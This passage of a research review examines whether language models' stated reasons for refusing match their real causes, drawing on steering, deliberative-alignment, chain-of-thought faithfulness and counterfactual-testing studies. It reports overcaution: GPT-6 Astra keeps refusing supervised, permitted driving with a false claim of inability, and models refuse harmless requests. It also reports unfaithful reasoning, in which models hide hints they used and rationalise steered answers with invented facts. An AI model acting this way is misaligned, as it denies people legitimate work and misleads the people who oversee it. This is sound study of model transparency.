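The 11 vectors nevertheless had nearly the same effect on whether Gemma refused. The researchers used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. Each vector raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. Llama 3 and Qwen behaved similarly, except that the vector for incomplete requests raised refusals of harmful prompts to only 65% in Llama and left them at 50% in Qwen. The effects varied more at lower steering strengths, so part of the similarity comes from steering so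 strongly that the model refuses nearly everything.

To examine the reasons, the researchers then steered each model on 25 harmful prompts per vector, all of which it already refused without steering, and had a language model classify the replies. The table shows the most common type of reply for six of the vectors, with its share.

| Vector built from | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
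| Requests that treat the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Requests for unsupported abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Requests with no definite answer | Inability, 92% | Safety, 48% | Inability, 80% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
| Requests for help with crime | Safety, 88% | Safety, 92% | Safety, 100% |
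| Requests for professional advice | Safety, 100% | Safety, 88% | Safety, 100% |

The reason Gemma gave for refusing depended largely on which vector was used. One test question asked how to steal money from an old lady. With the vector for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma replied that an AI assistant is not capable of stealing. With the vector for incomplete requests, it replied that it couldn't understand the question, even though the question is clear.

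The results for the other two models are less clear. Llama gave a safety reason about half the time under two of the vectors meant to produce something else. The last two rows are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompts were harmful and these models would normally give a safety reason anyway. The strongest evidence comes from the rows where a model instead gave a reason that didn't fit the request.

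In these cases, unlike the yoga refusal, the models would have refused even without the vector, but the vector changed the reason they gave. A user told that the model was incapable of theft would reasonably conclude that the request had failed on technical grounds, even though the model would have refused it anyway.

A vector built from requests about audio might also encode the topic of audio, and the model might be responding only to that. Joad and colleagues tested this by rewriting the 32 prompts behind a vector to keep the topic but call for a different kind of refusal. They rebuilt the vector and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26. For example, when asked about procedures for human taxidermy, the unsteered model called the practice illegal, while the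 steered model said that an AI can't perform actions in the real world.

That was the only large change among six rewrites. Three others, all towards safety reasons, raised the count from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could easily be chance, and the other two had no measurable effect. Joad and colleagues suggest that models keep giving a safety reason for refusing an obviously harmful request, however the vector is built. If they are right, the request limits which reasons a model will give, so a stated reason is at least loosely tied to the request.

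### Refusing first and finding the grounds later

If one intervention can make a model refuse and another can change its reason for refusing, the refusal and the reason may arise at different stages. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for those stages by tracing a request through a model's layers.

They wrote sets of four nearly identical questions. In one set, each question asks how to find a phone number:

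| Whose phone number? | Expected response |
|---|---|
| A made-up character in a novel | Refuse, because there is nothing to know |
| A named neighbour in the user's building | Refuse, because it is private |
| The Library of Congress | Answer |
| The building's management office | Answer |

The library question is the control for the fictional character, and the management office is the control for the neighbour. The researchers used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a copy of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept the 213 sets on which all six models refused the first two questions and answered the others.

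For each layer, Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for the control from those for the refused question and averaged the differences over the sets. This gave one vector for knowledge-based refusals and one for safety-based refusals. The two vectors were most similar between a quarter and half of the way through the model, where their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The researchers conclude that both kinds of refusal share a large common component.

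They also report that each vector has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the direction midway between the two. This adds no evidence beyond their cosine similarity, c, because for two vectors of length 1 the projection is always √((1 + c)/2). Even two vectors at right angles would score 0.71.

The grounds for refusing became distinct much later. Son and colleagues took the part of the knowledge vector that the safety vector did not share and measured how strongly it appeared at each layer. The measurement stayed near zero for both kinds of refusal through most of the model, and the two separated only in the last few layers. When the researchers translated the final layer's directions into words, the direction common to both kinds was linked to "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two kinds had words like "presently" at one end and "illegal" and "privacy" at the other. Son and colleagues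 call this "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why.

The timing is less certain than that name suggests. The researchers took their measuring direction from the final layer, which makes a difference more likely to appear there. When they used directions from other layers, the separation was still concentrated in the later layers. But they did not adjust this measure for the size of the activations, which usually grows from layer to layer, so late differences may look bigger than they are.

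Some information about the grounds for refusing also seems to be present in the early layers. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell refused questions from their controls. One trained on safety questions was right 80% to 86% of the time on knowledge questions, while one trained on knowledge questions was right only 58% to 63% of the time on safety questions. This gap appeared from the early layers onwards. If those layers held only a general commitment to refuse, both classifiers should have transferred about equally well. The grounds therefore probably become more distinct in the late layers rather than first appearing there.

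Son and colleagues also steered the models and found that adding either vector made them refuse more of the questions they would normally answer. The effect was large in the retrained Llama and small in the retrained Gemma. To show that the vectors also change the stated reason, they present replies to one matched pair of questions, in which the models talked about uncertainty with the knowledge vector added and about safety with the safety vector added. The counts from Joad and colleagues are much better evidence for the same point, since one pair is only an illustration.

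### What the training examples look like

The examples used in safety training may explain why a model's reasons would come after its refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most responses in a widely used safety dataset contain both a stock refusal, such as an apology and "I can't help with that", and an explanation. A model trained on responses that start with the refusal learns to write the refusal before any reason for it.

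Kim and Kim rearranged 256 of these responses and trained copies of the same models on each arrangement. They then tested the copies on harmless questions that share words with harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on one such test:

| Training responses contained | Harmless questions answered properly |
|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% |
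| Explanation only | 71% |

Each of the three versions complied with only 2% of the requests in the main test of harmful prompts, so the stock refusal at the start made the model refuse far more harmless questions without making it noticeably safer.

One of the harmless questions was how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on the usual arrangement refused to explain anything that might cause harm or damage, and advised the user to take care when handling balloons. The version trained only on explanations gave instructions. Kim and Kim think that stock refusals teach models to react to surface wording, in this case probably the phrase "blow up". If they are right, the advice about balloons resembles the warning about yoga, except that researchers caused the yoga warning by adding a vector, while the cause here is inferred from comparing the two trained models.

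### Can a late reason be true?

A reason that forms late can still be correct, so these results don't show that models refuse for no particular reason and then invent one.

In the study by Son and colleagues, "late" refers to the last layers of a single pass through the model. They measured at the final token of the prompt, so both stages were over before the model began writing. The grounds for refusing were therefore present before the written refusal, though they may have appeared too late to contribute to the commitment.

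The fact a model cites as its reason for refusing may have contributed to the refusal from the start, before the model formulated it as a reason. In the phone number example, all six models refused when the request was for the neighbour's number and answered when it was for the management office's. A model that said it refused because the user wanted a private person's phone number would be right in a useful sense, even if nothing resembling "privacy" was detectable until the last layers.

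The comparison can't show exactly which feature of the request mattered. Replacing the neighbour with the office removes a private individual from the question, but it also removes a personal name, and the model may have reacted to the name. The example of the administrator's network scan has the same problem, because the model may have reacted to the missing permission or only to the word "scan".

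Steering is also an unusual cause of refusal. In ordinary use, nobody adds a vector to a model's activations, and no text the model learned from describes refusing for that reason. The model may give true reasons for ordinary refusals and invent them only when it has no way to describe the cause. The split-brain case has the same limit. The steering experiments show that a model can give a specific, sensible reason that did not cause its refusal, but they don't measure what share of the 1,727 ethical reasons in the survey were of this kind.

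The models are also small. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models of 70 billion parameters or more, where they think the different kinds of refusal might be easier to separate. Son and colleagues repeated their main measurements on two newer models, the larger of which had only 12 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues included models of up to 72 billion parameters, but all their models date from 2024 or earlier. Outsiders usually can't inspect the activations of current frontier models, so they have to judge a stated reason by whether the model's behaviour fits it.

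### GPT-6 Astra and the Toyota Corolla

When researchers asked a frontier model to drive a car, it gave reasons that did not fit its behaviour. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected general-purpose AI models to a 2022 Toyota Corolla in a parking lot. The models received camera images and sent steering and speed commands to drive the car slowly around a course marked with cones, while a licensed driver sat at the wheel with a foot over the brake.

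During development, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive a real vehicle. When a tool reported that it was connected to one, Astra replied, "I can't steer or accelerate a real vehicle." The researchers described the driver, the safety precautions and more than ten earlier supervised drives. Astra answered that driver supervision "and path approval don't remove that restriction", and it began refusing earlier, before using any tool. In one set of 16 conversations, the researchers told Astra to act without deliberating. It never drove, and in 12 of them it refused before they gave the signal to start. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, drove when given the same instruction.

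In one conversation, Astra said it was ready and then refused when told to go. When the operator asked whether anything could convince it, Astra said no "wording, waiver, or additional assurance" would let it command a physical car, and apologised for saying it was ready.

The researchers eventually reworded the task to focus on what the model had to do, with less about the physical car, and cut the tool's reports to basics such as speed and steering. They also put "sandbox" in the name of the system that connected the model to the car. After these changes, every model drove on every attempt. Only Astra finished the course, on its second try.

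Astra's "can't" was false if it meant that Astra lacked the ability, and if it meant that a rule forbade it, the rule did not operate as Astra described. Astra had sometimes driven in earlier trials even when the prompt began "You are controlling a real 2022 Toyota Corolla". Ramabadran and colleagues also mention another team's test, in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions for a robot arm. That result is hard to reconcile with a firm restriction on moving physical objects.

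Part of Astra's stated reason was probably true. Astra refused consistently once the tool's report identified the car as a physical vehicle, so that fact seems to have made a difference. Astra may also have taken the final set-up for a simulation because of the word "sandbox", in which case it could have driven while still following a rule against driving real cars. The camera images make this less likely, because when the researchers had earlier told models outright that the task was a simulation, some started driving, then concluded from the images that the car was real.

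The researchers were trying to get a benchmark working, not running a controlled experiment. They changed the prompt, the tools and the name between the early refusals and the final trials, so we can't tell which change mattered most. They think Astra's willingness depended on how explicitly and how often the set-up stressed that the stakes were physical. If so, each reassurance about brakes and licensed drivers was another reminder of the danger, which would explain why reassurance made the refusals come sooner.

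If they are right, the accurate explanation would have been that the instructions overemphasised physical risk. A developer could have acted on that immediately. Astra instead described a fixed restriction, and a developer who believed it would have stopped trying.

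## Does writing the reasoning before the answer prevent rationalisation?

A self-report written after a refusal can't have shaped it. An obvious remedy is to have the model state the intent of a request and the rule that applies before it answers. The reason is then part of the input to the answer and may affect it, though Somov and colleagues' experiments with edited checklists showed that a model can ignore what it has just written.

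### How deliberative alignment works

Deliberative alignment is the main training method built on this idea. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company used it on its o-series models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. Earlier methods used safety rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model never saw the rules and had to infer them from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model their text, in four steps:

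1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety examples.
2. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt and gives the model a request. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, then an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, scores the results so that OpenAI can filter them.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers that remain. The model now has to recall the rules, because it can no longer read them.
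4. The model answers more requests, and the scoring model rewards answers that follow the rules.

The rules in step 2 depend on the safety category of the request. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the method, used GPT-4o to sort requests into eight categories. For example, a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details went under privacy. The researchers then gave DeepSeek-R1 about 41,000 requests, each with the policy for its category, and it wrote the reasoning. Each request therefore had an intent class before the reasoning was written, but only while the researchers were making the training examples. The finished model receives only the request, so it generates any class or rule that appears in its reasoning.

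OpenAI illustrates the result with a request in a simple letter-substitution code. The user wants to take untraceable payments for a pornographic site so that the police can't find him. The o1 model decodes the message, notes that the user is trying to trick it, refers to the policy on helping people break the law and concludes that it must refuse. It replies only "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", and everything that might explain the refusal is in the chain of thought.

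On OpenAI's benchmarks, o1 resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o did, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. Improving on both suggests that the training did more than make the model refuse more often. But these benchmarks score only answers, and a model could get the same scores even if its references to policy had no effect on its answers. The request might separately cause the reference and the refusal, much as the word "scan" might cause both a refusal and the label that a logging program adds later.

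The last training step doesn't rule out rationalisation. According to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, the judge model scores the responses against the rules. Scoring only the response avoids rewarding reasoning for looking good, but it means the model gets no extra reward for citing the rule that actually influenced its response.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested the method on open models. They used seven reasoning models as teachers and trained six smaller models, of up to 14 billion parameters, on the teachers' safety reasoning. The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, often after reasoning of the right kind. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt, the students answered safely more than half the time on many of the prompts they had failed.

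Whether such a model refuses therefore depends partly on chance, and no statement about policy could fully explain why it refused one time and complied another. But each of the eight responses came with new reasoning, so the chance variation may have come from the reasoning.

### Does the reasoning settle whether the model refuses?

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, separated these possibilities. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline requests to four open-weight reasoning models. For each request, each model wrote five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain. If the reasoning made no difference, the answers that followed a single chain of thought would vary as much as all 25 answers.

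They varied much less in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model trained with deliberative alignment, it was almost certain whether it would refuse once its chain of thought was complete. Its compliance scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.003. Some of this consistency is because it refused most of the requests.

This is good evidence that the reasoning as a whole affects refusals. It is weaker evidence that the rule in the reasoning does, because a chain of thought often ends with a verdict, as o1's did with "I must refuse". A model that has just written those words will probably refuse whatever came before them. On maths problems, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models given a finished chain of thought containing a wrong answer repeated that answer 63% to 100% of the time, regardless of the steps leading to it.

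Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model continue from there ten times. They did this for 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome clearly depended on which chain of thought the model wrote. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome gradually became more certain. In a small Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence often determined the outcome.

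One request was for instructions on identity theft. When the Llama model's reasoning began by noting that "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused all 15 times. When the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", it complied nearly every time. The openings differ in whose question it seems to be, and neither contains a rule or a judgement of harm. If the reasoning before a refusal went on to call identity theft illegal, an auditor would take that as the reason for refusing, although identity theft was just as illegal when the model complied.

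### Answers that exist before the reasoning

A model may also be inclined towards one answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for this in five chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether an action was socially acceptable and whether a statement about sport was plausible.

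Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the colon. Using 500 training questions, they built a vector w by comparing the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" with those for questions it went on to answer "no". Arditi and colleagues built their refusal vector in the same way.

Cox and colleagues predicted the model's answer to a new question by measuring how closely its activations aligned with w. They report accuracy as AUC, which is the chance that a question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

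In a separate test, they took 50 correct answers per task and replaced the reasoning with three dots. These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Correct answers that changed without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% |
| Social acceptability | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% |
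| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% |
| Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% |

On the first two tasks, the reasoning barely improved accuracy, and the answer could be predicted almost perfectly before the reasoning began. Answers on the logic task were the least predictable for all five models, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.88.

The sport answers were highly predictable in advance, but half the correct ones changed when the reasoning was missing, so predictable answers are evidently not always settled in advance. This was the largest exception. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed.

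Written reasoning can also affect an answer even when the model would have reached one without it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed more than half its correct answers about anachronisms, the task on which it needed reasoning least.

To test whether w affected the answers, the researchers took questions a model had answered correctly and steered the model towards the opposite answer at every token after the prompt. The answers often flipped. Steering equally strongly in a random direction also flipped some answers, but was less effective in every case.

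Some of the flipped answers came with invented facts. In one example, the model had correctly judged a statement about Lionel Messi to be implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concluded that the statement was plausible. Another model, GPT-5-mini, classified the reasoning behind the flipped answers. A random sample of 200 broke down as follows:

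| Premises | Conclusion | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false | Follows from them | 47 |
| All true | Doesn't follow | 40 |
| At least one false | Doesn't follow | 108 |
| All true | Follows | 5 |

Every answer in the sample was wrong, so the last row should be empty, and the cases there are GPT-5-mini's classification mistakes. When it classified the same 200 cases again, 81.5% of its labels matched. False premises appeared in 155 cases, but that rate shouldn't be expected in ordinary use, because strong steering damages a model's ability to reason. One reply defended an action with the non-word "choyevness". The 47 cases in the first row are more worrying because they are coherent arguments for an answer that someone else had chosen.

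The steering may not have changed an early decision. Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have altered that answer directly, especially in the 40 cases where the premises stayed true. Where the model invented premises, the false reasoning may have contributed to the answer. For example, steering towards "plausible" may have led the model to write that Messi plays basketball, and that sentence may then have produced the answer. Cox and colleagues argue against this by citing the cases where true premises preceded a wrong conclusion, but the Messi case may have worked differently.

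The effect was also much weaker in GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tried. Its answers were highly predictable only for anachronisms, and steering was hardly more effective than a random push. They suspect that training a model to reason makes its answers depend more on what it writes.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger effects in reasoning models deciding whether to call a tool, such as a search program. They could predict the decision from activations with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often rationalised the new decision instead of resisting it. Neither study tested refusals, but a quick choice about whether to act seems more like a refusal than a logic puzzle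 does.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns against reading too much into such predictions. In its experiments, the final answer was unpredictable sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but the prediction score reached 0.857 one token before. A probe can therefore pick up a word that the model is about to write. This is a serious problem for probes placed late in the reasoning, but less of one for Cox and colleagues, who measured before the reasoning began.

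Telling a model to ignore an answer it already has may not prevent rationalisation. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model questions with finished answers and asked it to write the reasoning in between, a way of producing training data. They measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, its reasoning shared fewer words with the answer but depended on it more by this measure. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of something and have to keep it in mind to avoid it. The answer was in the prompt, so the result may not apply to an answer that exists only in a model's activations.

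### Hints that models use without mentioning

Another line of research, which began with Turpin and colleagues in 2023, puts the cause of an answer in the question instead of changing the model's activations. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their chains of thought didn't mention it.

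In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer hidden in metadata and information obtained unethically. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

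Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

The newest DeepSeek model in the study therefore disclosed far more than DeepSeek-R1 had in Anthropic's study. Some of that difference may come from the scoring. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Models also acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to a user's opinion, but only 35.5% of "consistency" hints.

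The disclosures were mostly in the chain of thought, which users may not see. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it when they answer. But final answers are also shorter, and a keyword search can count a passing mention of the hint as an acknowledgement. An administrator who gets only the final answer will usually miss the disclosure, and one who gets a summary of the reasoning will see it only if the summary includes it.

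Hints are an unusual kind of cause because a model can copy a suggested answer without any intermediate steps, and so can use the hint without mentioning it. Not every task can be done this way.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

*The Last Word Often Wins* also tested how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first. The researchers had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solve 200 school maths problems, stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. Of the problems it eventually got right, the model could answer fewer than 4% after the first step. Its accuracy then rose gradually as it wrote more. The model can't rationalise an answer it hasn't reached yet, so reasoning of this kind carries information about how it got there.

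Some decisions also seem to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, a probe of the model's activations predicted its choice barely better than the input text did, with scores of 0.64 to 0.68 against 0.63. At the end, the probe's score jumped to 0.976. The jump means little by itself, since the probe may just be detecting what the model has already written. The low scores before it are better evidence that the decision formed late, although the probe could have missed an earlier decision.

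For safety decisions, it is harder to tell which kind of reasoning a model is using. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-4B act as a music assistant that must accept or refuse playlist requests. Halfway through the model's reasoning, they inserted a flawed step. For example, when the model was about to refuse a playlist celebrating fascist history, they might insert the claim that musical taste is subjective and the playlist is therefore fine.

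Li and colleagues called a case "hard" if the flawed step changed the decision and "easy" if it didn't. They tracked how strongly the model's activations aligned with a direction for unsafe content. The flawed step shifted this alignment for many steps in hard cases, but only briefly in easy ones.

The names "hard" and "easy" are a little misleading, because they don't describe how difficult a person would find the request. A request for classic rock was a hard case, and a request for a bar crawl playlist was an easy one. Someone reading the two transcripts would have had no obvious way to predict which chain of thought mattered, so a rule such as "trust the reasoning when the task is difficult" doesn't help much with refusals like these.

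Writing the reasoning first helps when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. In OpenAI's example, o1 could hardly have objected to the payment request before decoding it, so at least the decoding was probably necessary. If someone asks for ransomware in plain English, the model can recognise the request at once, and the paragraph about policy may add nothing. The same training produced both pieces of reasoning, and they could look equally careful. In the network scan example, the reasoning may or may not have been needed, since the model may only be reacting to the word "scan".

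### Asking for a reason can change the decision

Even a reason that did shape the answer may not describe how the system behaves when it isn't asked for reasons. Psychologists have found that putting reasons into words can change people's preferences. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) looked for a similar effect in 20 language models.

The models chose between pairs of gambles, such as one with a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing. The researchers asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence justification, or with a short mathematical justification. They repeated every question ten times and compared the choices with those of an ideal player who always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff.

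Asking for a reason changed the choices of conversational models more than those of reasoning models. A one-sentence justification moved most models closer to the ideal player. A mathematical justification often moved them part of the way back, which is surprising because the ideal player calculates the average payoff. Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models, which have no special training in mathematical reasoning, may have written more without reasoning better. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from the ideal with either kind of justification. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were stable throughout.

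Ge and colleagues didn't separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. If a model chose first, its explanation can't have affected the choice, but the instruction to explain could have, because it was already in the prompt. A company could therefore change its model's decisions by adding a field for the reason, even if the model fills in that field last.

The effect isn't universal. Kim and Kim added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of the models they had trained on different arrangements of refusals and explanations. This had much less effect than the training examples. How often the models answered harmless questions changed only slightly and inconsistently, and the models trained on stock refusals still refused far more of them.

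Suppose a company asks its model to declare an intent class and an active constraint, but only for the 1% of requests that it audits. Audited requests then go through a slightly different process from the rest. The audit records might accurately describe how the model handles scans when it has to give a reason, but if the administrator's scan was not in the sample, the model refused it without that instruction. The company could ask for the declaration on every request, or run the same requests with and without the instruction and compare how often the model refuses.

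## How can a stated reason be tested?

We can test a stated reason much as a company can learn what an instruction does by comparing refusals with and without it. If a system refused a request because of one feature, a request that differs only in that feature should get a different answer. Anyone who gives the reason is committed to this prediction, even if they didn't mean to make one.

There are three possible reasons for the refusal in the network scan case. Two are in the decision record, which contains the intent class "cyber" and a rule against high-risk security work for unvetted users. The third is in the model's self-report, which mentions that scanning without permission can be illegal. If the "cyber" label caused the refusal, the request should succeed under a harmless label. If the rule caused it, the same request should succeed from a vetted account. If concern about permission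 caused it, evidence of permission should be enough to get the full script. The administrator can check the last prediction in a few minutes, but only the provider can change the label.

One attempt at each version is rarely enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to treating a single run as decisive, because a model's answers and explanations can both vary between runs of the same prompt. Comparing refusal rates over, say, 50 runs of each version is safer. Each run also needs a new conversation, because after a refusal Anthropic's service may send later turns directly to a fallback model.

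### Changing what the reason names

Some stated reasons can be shown to be false by checking them against the prompt, without an experiment. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open-weight models to choose among possible answers to a quiz question, each with a short profile, and to say what was missing from the profile of an answer they had ruled out. When the models named a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact about 32% of the time. Similarly, the model might tell the administrator "you didn't say whose network this is" when the request did say. That statement would be false, but it could still describe why the model refused, since the model may have overlooked the sentence.

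The administrator can test this by adding a sentence saying that they run the network and have written permission for the scan. If the model refuses about as often and still cites a lack of permission, that is evidence against the self-report. The administrator should also change something the self-report doesn't mention, such as replacing "scan" with "check which machines respond". If the model then writes the full script, the wording affected its response and the self-report didn't include it.

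A model can also propose the change itself. The administrator asks the model for the smallest edit to the request that would get it to answer, then submits the edited request in a new conversation. If the model refuses, it was wrong about what would change its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used similar self-consistency checks and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. It found no reason to put more trust in free-form explanations, which such checks can't evaluate.

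Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned the idea of changing one feature into a measurement. A separate model listed the concepts in a question and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version and estimated how far each change moved the distribution of answers:

effect of a concept = average over its other values of D(new answers ‖ original answers)

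D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The researchers also measured how often the model's explanations presented the concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two measurements across concepts, so a model scores 1 if its explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects.

In one question, a rich man and a poor man were helping with a bake sale. The rich man was checking the oven, the poor man wanted help measuring, and GPT-4o had to say which of them was generally incompetent. It nearly always chose "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the scene as its reason. Every explanation mentioned what the men were doing, which had an estimated effect of 0.03 on its answer, but none mentioned their wealth, which had an estimated effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about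 wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help, although the scene was just as ambiguous.

Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training that makes models decline to judge people when the question describes their social identity. If they are right, the stated reason hid the influence of a safety measure, and the administrator faces a very similar problem. A model might say it refused because it can't tell whose network this is, even though it would have answered an equally vague request on a topic other than security.

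On 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide, overlapping margins of error. Scores on 30 medical exam questions were lower, from 0.30 to 0.50. The scores don't show which influences the explanations omit. GPT-3.5 had the highest score on the first set, but its explanations omitted the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o's explanations more often omitted the effect of safety measures.

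### Supplying the missing fact

Rastogi's main experiment, from September 2026, tested rejections by supplying the fact that the model had called missing. In one example, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B chose one of six films, and its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi took a sentence about a director's death from another film's profile, changed the title and added it to the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*. The added sentence was false, but it could still test the stated reason, which was only that the information was absent. Asked again in a fresh conversation, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence.

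This result seems to support the stated reason, but adding any sentence to that profile might have had the same effect. Rastogi therefore also tried an irrelevant sentence of similar length, claiming that the film was a season of Chile's second football division. The model kept its original choice. To test whether the location of the edit also mattered, Rastogi then added each sentence to the profile of a film the model had never mentioned. Neither sentence changed the model's choice.

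The study applied this procedure to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, once with four candidates per question and once with six. Each cell in the table gives the number of cases where only the first edit moved the choice to the edited candidate, then the number where only the second did. The p-values are adjusted for the study's twelve comparisons, and values below 0.05 count as significant.

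| Edits compared | Four candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at the rejected candidate | 25 to 7 (p = 0.021) | 32 to 15 (p = 0.149) |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, both at an unmentioned candidate | 17 to 6 (p = 0.243) | 22 to 5 (p = 0.017) |
| Missing fact, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 34 to 18 (p = 0.243) | 51 to 25 (p = 0.035) |
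| Irrelevant sentence, at the rejected or an unmentioned candidate | 19 to 9 (p = 0.349) | 36 to 9 (p = 0.0008) |

The best evidence that the stated reasons mattered is the 25 to 7 result in the first row, an odds ratio of 3.57 (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). This result stays significant whichever of the three models Rastogi leaves out. But Rastogi had designed the experiment around the comparison in the row below, which tests an unmentioned candidate when there are four options. If a model generally prefers candidates whose profiles state a date of death, that fact should help the unmentioned candidate too. The counts lean that way, but the result isn't significant. The same comparison was significant with six candidates, but only because of one model, Mistral 7B. Three further models, all related to Qwen, produced no significant results.

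The clearest result in the table is that, with six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice far more often when added to the rejected candidate than to an unmentioned one. This difference has nothing to do with the content of the reason. A rejected candidate is often the runner-up, and before any edit these models gave it about twice the probability of the unmentioned one. A small disturbance might therefore be enough to put it first. Rastogi could check this explanation properly in only one model and neither confirmed it nor ruled it out.

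If the system only just refuses a request, a small change in wording may similarly reverse the decision. When the administrator adds the sentence about permission, some of the change in the refusal rate could come from adding any sentence at all. The administrator therefore needs a third version of the request, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, perhaps about the office's opening hours. The test supports the self-report only if the sentence about permission reduces refusals more than the one about opening hours.

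Even the 25 to 7 result has other possible explanations. The missing facts came from related profiles, so they read more naturally than the irrelevant sentences. In the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00 and was no longer significant. The missing facts also named another candidate more often (28% against 4%), but the odds ratio rose to 4.75 among pairs in which neither sentence did so. Rastogi concludes that it is still unknown whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

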